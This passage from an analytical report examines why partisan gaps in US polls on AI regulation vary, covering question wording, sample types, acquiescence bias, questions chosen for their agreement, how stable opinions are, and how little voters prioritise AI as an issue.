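Pollsters can also name a harm instead of an institution. In earlier sections, questions about specific dangers, such as deepfakes or a model found to pose a risk, often produced gaps near zero. But the size of the gap depends on the harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to damage privacy, and the gap was the same for children's safety online. It was 16 points for jobs and 21 for the environment, an issue that already divided the parties before AI.

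A list of harms at the start of a questionnaire seems to make less difference. In its 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation told respondents that people had used AI to create misinformation, make misleading fake videos and steal private data. Its 2026 AI questions opened with a neutral remark that there was "much talk" about AI and "debates about whether and how much it should be regulated". National support for testing AI programs was almost the same both times.

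### Random samples and volunteers

Four of the five polls in the table recruited people at random or interviewed them by telephone. Three of those four found gaps of 21 to 29 points, while Vanderbilt's found a gap of −5. The fifth, the Massachusetts poll, used YouGov's panel of volunteers and found a gap of 12. UMass Amherst explains that YouGov interviewed 1,081 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched a model of the adult population on gender, age, race and education. Vanderbilt's result makes it hard to conclude that opt-in samples understate the partisan divide, as they might if people who enjoy filling in surveys are unusual in some way that weighting misses.

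Pollsters who recruit at random have tended to ask people to judge the government, while AIPI and Maryland, which use opt-in panels, mostly ask about proposals, so it is hard to separate the effect of the sample from that of the question. The best way is to compare polls that differ in only one of the two.

SSRS conducted both the Vanderbilt and Annenberg polls, and both were collecting responses in late February 2026. The gap between the parties was −5 points in Vanderbilt's poll and +24 in Annenberg's. After weighting, each gap has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, and the 29-point difference between them has a margin of about 11. Chance, timing and the choice of survey company can't explain the difference, so the most likely cause is the wording and answer options.

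Questions on data centres allow the opposite comparison, in which the subject stays roughly the same and the type of sample changes. In Annenberg's random sample in the summer of 2026, Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres in their area. AIPI's opt-in sample, asked that June about banning local data centres, showed party gaps of 14 and 15 points. The party gaps were nearly the same even though the two samples gave very different results for young people. Together, the two comparisons suggest that sample type is unlikely to explain swings of 20 points or more, though it could still account for a few points in either direction.

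The type of sample and the way a pollster sorts respondents both matter less for partisans than for people outside the parties. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 72% of independents in its spring survey thought the government had done too little about AI. The August report puts that figure at 61% for the same survey, because Annenberg also counted people who named no party as independents, which raised the group's size from 115 to 162. The figures for Democrats and Republicans are the same in both publications.

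### Answers that ignore the question

Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, a habit called acquiescence bias. The Massachusetts question is vulnerable to this bias because it offered only one statement, that the government should strictly regulate AI. Pollsters can measure the bias cleanly by giving a statement to a random half of the sample and its opposite to the other half. If 60% of the first group agree that AI needs strict rules and 55% of the second agree that it doesn't, at least 15% of people would agree with either statement. No pollster discussed here has published such an experiment on AI rules.

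The survey by Eom and colleagues allows a rough estimate because it asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with two nearly opposite statements: first that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, then that it would make life worse.

| | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make life better | 45.4% | 25.9% |
| AI will make life worse | 34.9% | 34.6% |

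Without any bias, the share of people who agree with "better" should equal the share who disagree with "worse", but it is 11 points higher. Likewise, the share who agree with "worse" is 9 points higher than the share who disagree with "better". An agreement bias of about 10% would produce both differences. This is a correlation within one survey rather than an experiment, and some people may sincerely expect AI to improve life in some ways and worsen it in others.

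A bias of that size can turn a 55% result into a majority that doesn't exist, but it has little effect on the party gap. Suppose that a share $c$ of each party answers without regard to the question, and that a share $b$ of those people happen to choose the answer in favour of regulation. If $D$ and $R$ are the true levels of support among everyone else, the measured gap is

$$\left[(1-c)D + cb\right] - \left[(1-c)R + cb\right] = (1-c)(D-R)$$

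so $b$ drops out. With $c$ at 10%, a true gap of 22 points becomes 20. Shrinking it to the 12 points of the Massachusetts poll would take 45%, and no value of $c$ can turn it negative.

The same formula covers careless and bogus answers, which are a particular concern in opt-in panels, where some people click through without reading. Here $c$ could be much larger. In the seven-country experiment, 44% of the Americans failed an attention check. If they had all answered at random throughout, a 22-point gap would have shrunk to about 12. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, since people who miss one instruction don't necessarily ignore everything else, and preferences in that experiment were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

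AIPI gives less weight to people who fail attention checks. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone can pass a check and still answer the policy questions carelessly.

The formula does not hold if one party has a larger share of respondents who answer at random. Suppose true support is 80% in both parties, but 20% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans choose at random between two options. Measured support would then be 74% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans, a gap of −3 points. Small negative gaps in opt-in polls could arise this way. Attention-check results for each party would show whether random answering differs between them.

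### Questions chosen for their agreement

The gap between the parties depends as much on which questions a poll asks as on how people answer them. In October 2026 the Program for Public Consultation announced that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally, and on 82 of them in every competitive state and district it had surveyed. The policies covered fourteen topics, from AI to Social Security.

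The program had chosen the questions because its earlier surveys, and some by other pollsters, had found majorities for them in both parties. This kind of selection can make agreement look more common than it is. For example, a pollster might test 200 proposals and find that 100 have majority support in both parties, then ask again about only those 100 a year later and find that 95 still do. The second survey would appear to show 95% agreement, though the rate among the original 200 was 50%, because it measured only how well agreement lasted.

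The program's director, Steven Kull, concludes that there is "far more common ground among the American people than there is in Congress". That may well be true, but a list of proposals selected for agreement can't show it. A fair test would draw proposals at random from the bills before Congress and compare the public's answers with members' votes.

The repeated questions are useful evidence that support for the AI treaty and the tests for AI programs persists without the original briefings and in places with hard-fought elections. Both proposals won majorities of both parties in all 39 states and districts. Support for some other policies faded. Military aid to Ukraine, for example, won Republican majorities in only 31 of the 39.

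A count of bipartisan majorities also doesn't show the size of the gap. In Annenberg's survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government has done too little. That would count as common ground, and so would a hypothetical result of 95% and 51%. From the Annenberg result, one newspaper can report that the parties agree on AI and another that they are 22 points apart.

### How firm the opinions are

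Of Annenberg's 1,320 respondents in the summer of 2026, 1,241 had also taken the spring survey about four months earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center could therefore measure how consistent individuals were, which is not possible with two separate samples. It reports the correlation between respondents' spring and summer answers. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first answer does not help predict the second.

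| Question | Correlation over four months |
|---|---|
| How often they use AI | 0.66 |
| Expected effect of AI on the country | 0.64 |
| How much they have heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Building data centres in their area | 0.55 |

These correlations are moderate. Part of the inconsistency comes from how people fill in surveys, because even their answers about how often they use AI, which they should know, correlated at only 0.66, though some had also changed their habits. The rise in opposition doesn't fully explain the low figure for data centres, because the correlation would have stayed at 1 if everybody had become more hostile by the same amount.

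Annenberg gives no correlation for its question on whether the government has done too little. The total stayed at about two thirds, but a steady total can hide a lot of movement if people switch in both directions. If a share $p$ gives an answer in both surveys and the correlation is $r$, the share of people who change their answer is

$$2p(1-p)(1-r)$$

With $p$ at two thirds and $r$ at 0.6, roughly what the other questions show, about 18% of people would have switched to or from "too little" within four months, even though the overall share giving that answer hardly changed. The party gap was also steady, at 24 points and then 22.

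Many people still know little about AI. The share of adults who have heard "a lot" about it rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, but about half have still heard only a little or nothing (Pew Research Center, 2026). In Quinnipiac's survey, 63% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it. Opinions based on so little knowledge could change quickly, perhaps more so among Republicans than Democrats.

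### Few people vote on AI

People can hold an opinion firmly and still not vote on it. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters in the same poll thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Voters who thought this but did not rank AI among their top two issues made up 25% of the sample, or more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. So they either cared more about other political issues or did not take their own answer very seriously.

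This means a politician can ignore a large majority at fairly little electoral risk. If one in ten of the voters who put AI in their top two changed party over it, 0.6% of the electorate would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 1.2 points if they all switched in the same direction. This would decide only very close races. A company or donor with a strong interest in the outcome may matter more to a candidate than a 70% majority that votes on inflation.

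In the November exit poll, more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. This does not necessarily contradict the point above, because people will readily call an issue major when a pollster names it but are much less likely to rank it above every other issue. Most Republican opponents of data centres still voted Republican.

Jain replies that broad support can have little political effect until something makes an issue real. He points to abortion. For years, polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular, without this seeming to threaten Republicans. Then the court overturned it in 2022, and opinion "just collapsed." His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that AI will become a leading issue only through a crisis. On this view, a politician who votes against AI safety rules today takes a risk that current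 polls can't measure.

Abortion is an imperfect guide, because the parties had argued over it for decades and most voters had already made up their minds. When AI becomes prominent, voters will hear from party leaders just as they start to care about the issue, and the leaders may disagree. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg survey, thinks that the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could benefit. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

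Data centres are the one AI issue that has already become prominent. As protests spread in 2026, opposition to them in Annenberg's surveys rose about as much among Republicans as among Democrats, so the gap between the parties stayed about the same. But politicians from both parties had joined the opposition, and they might split more along party lines in a dispute over licensing or a pause.
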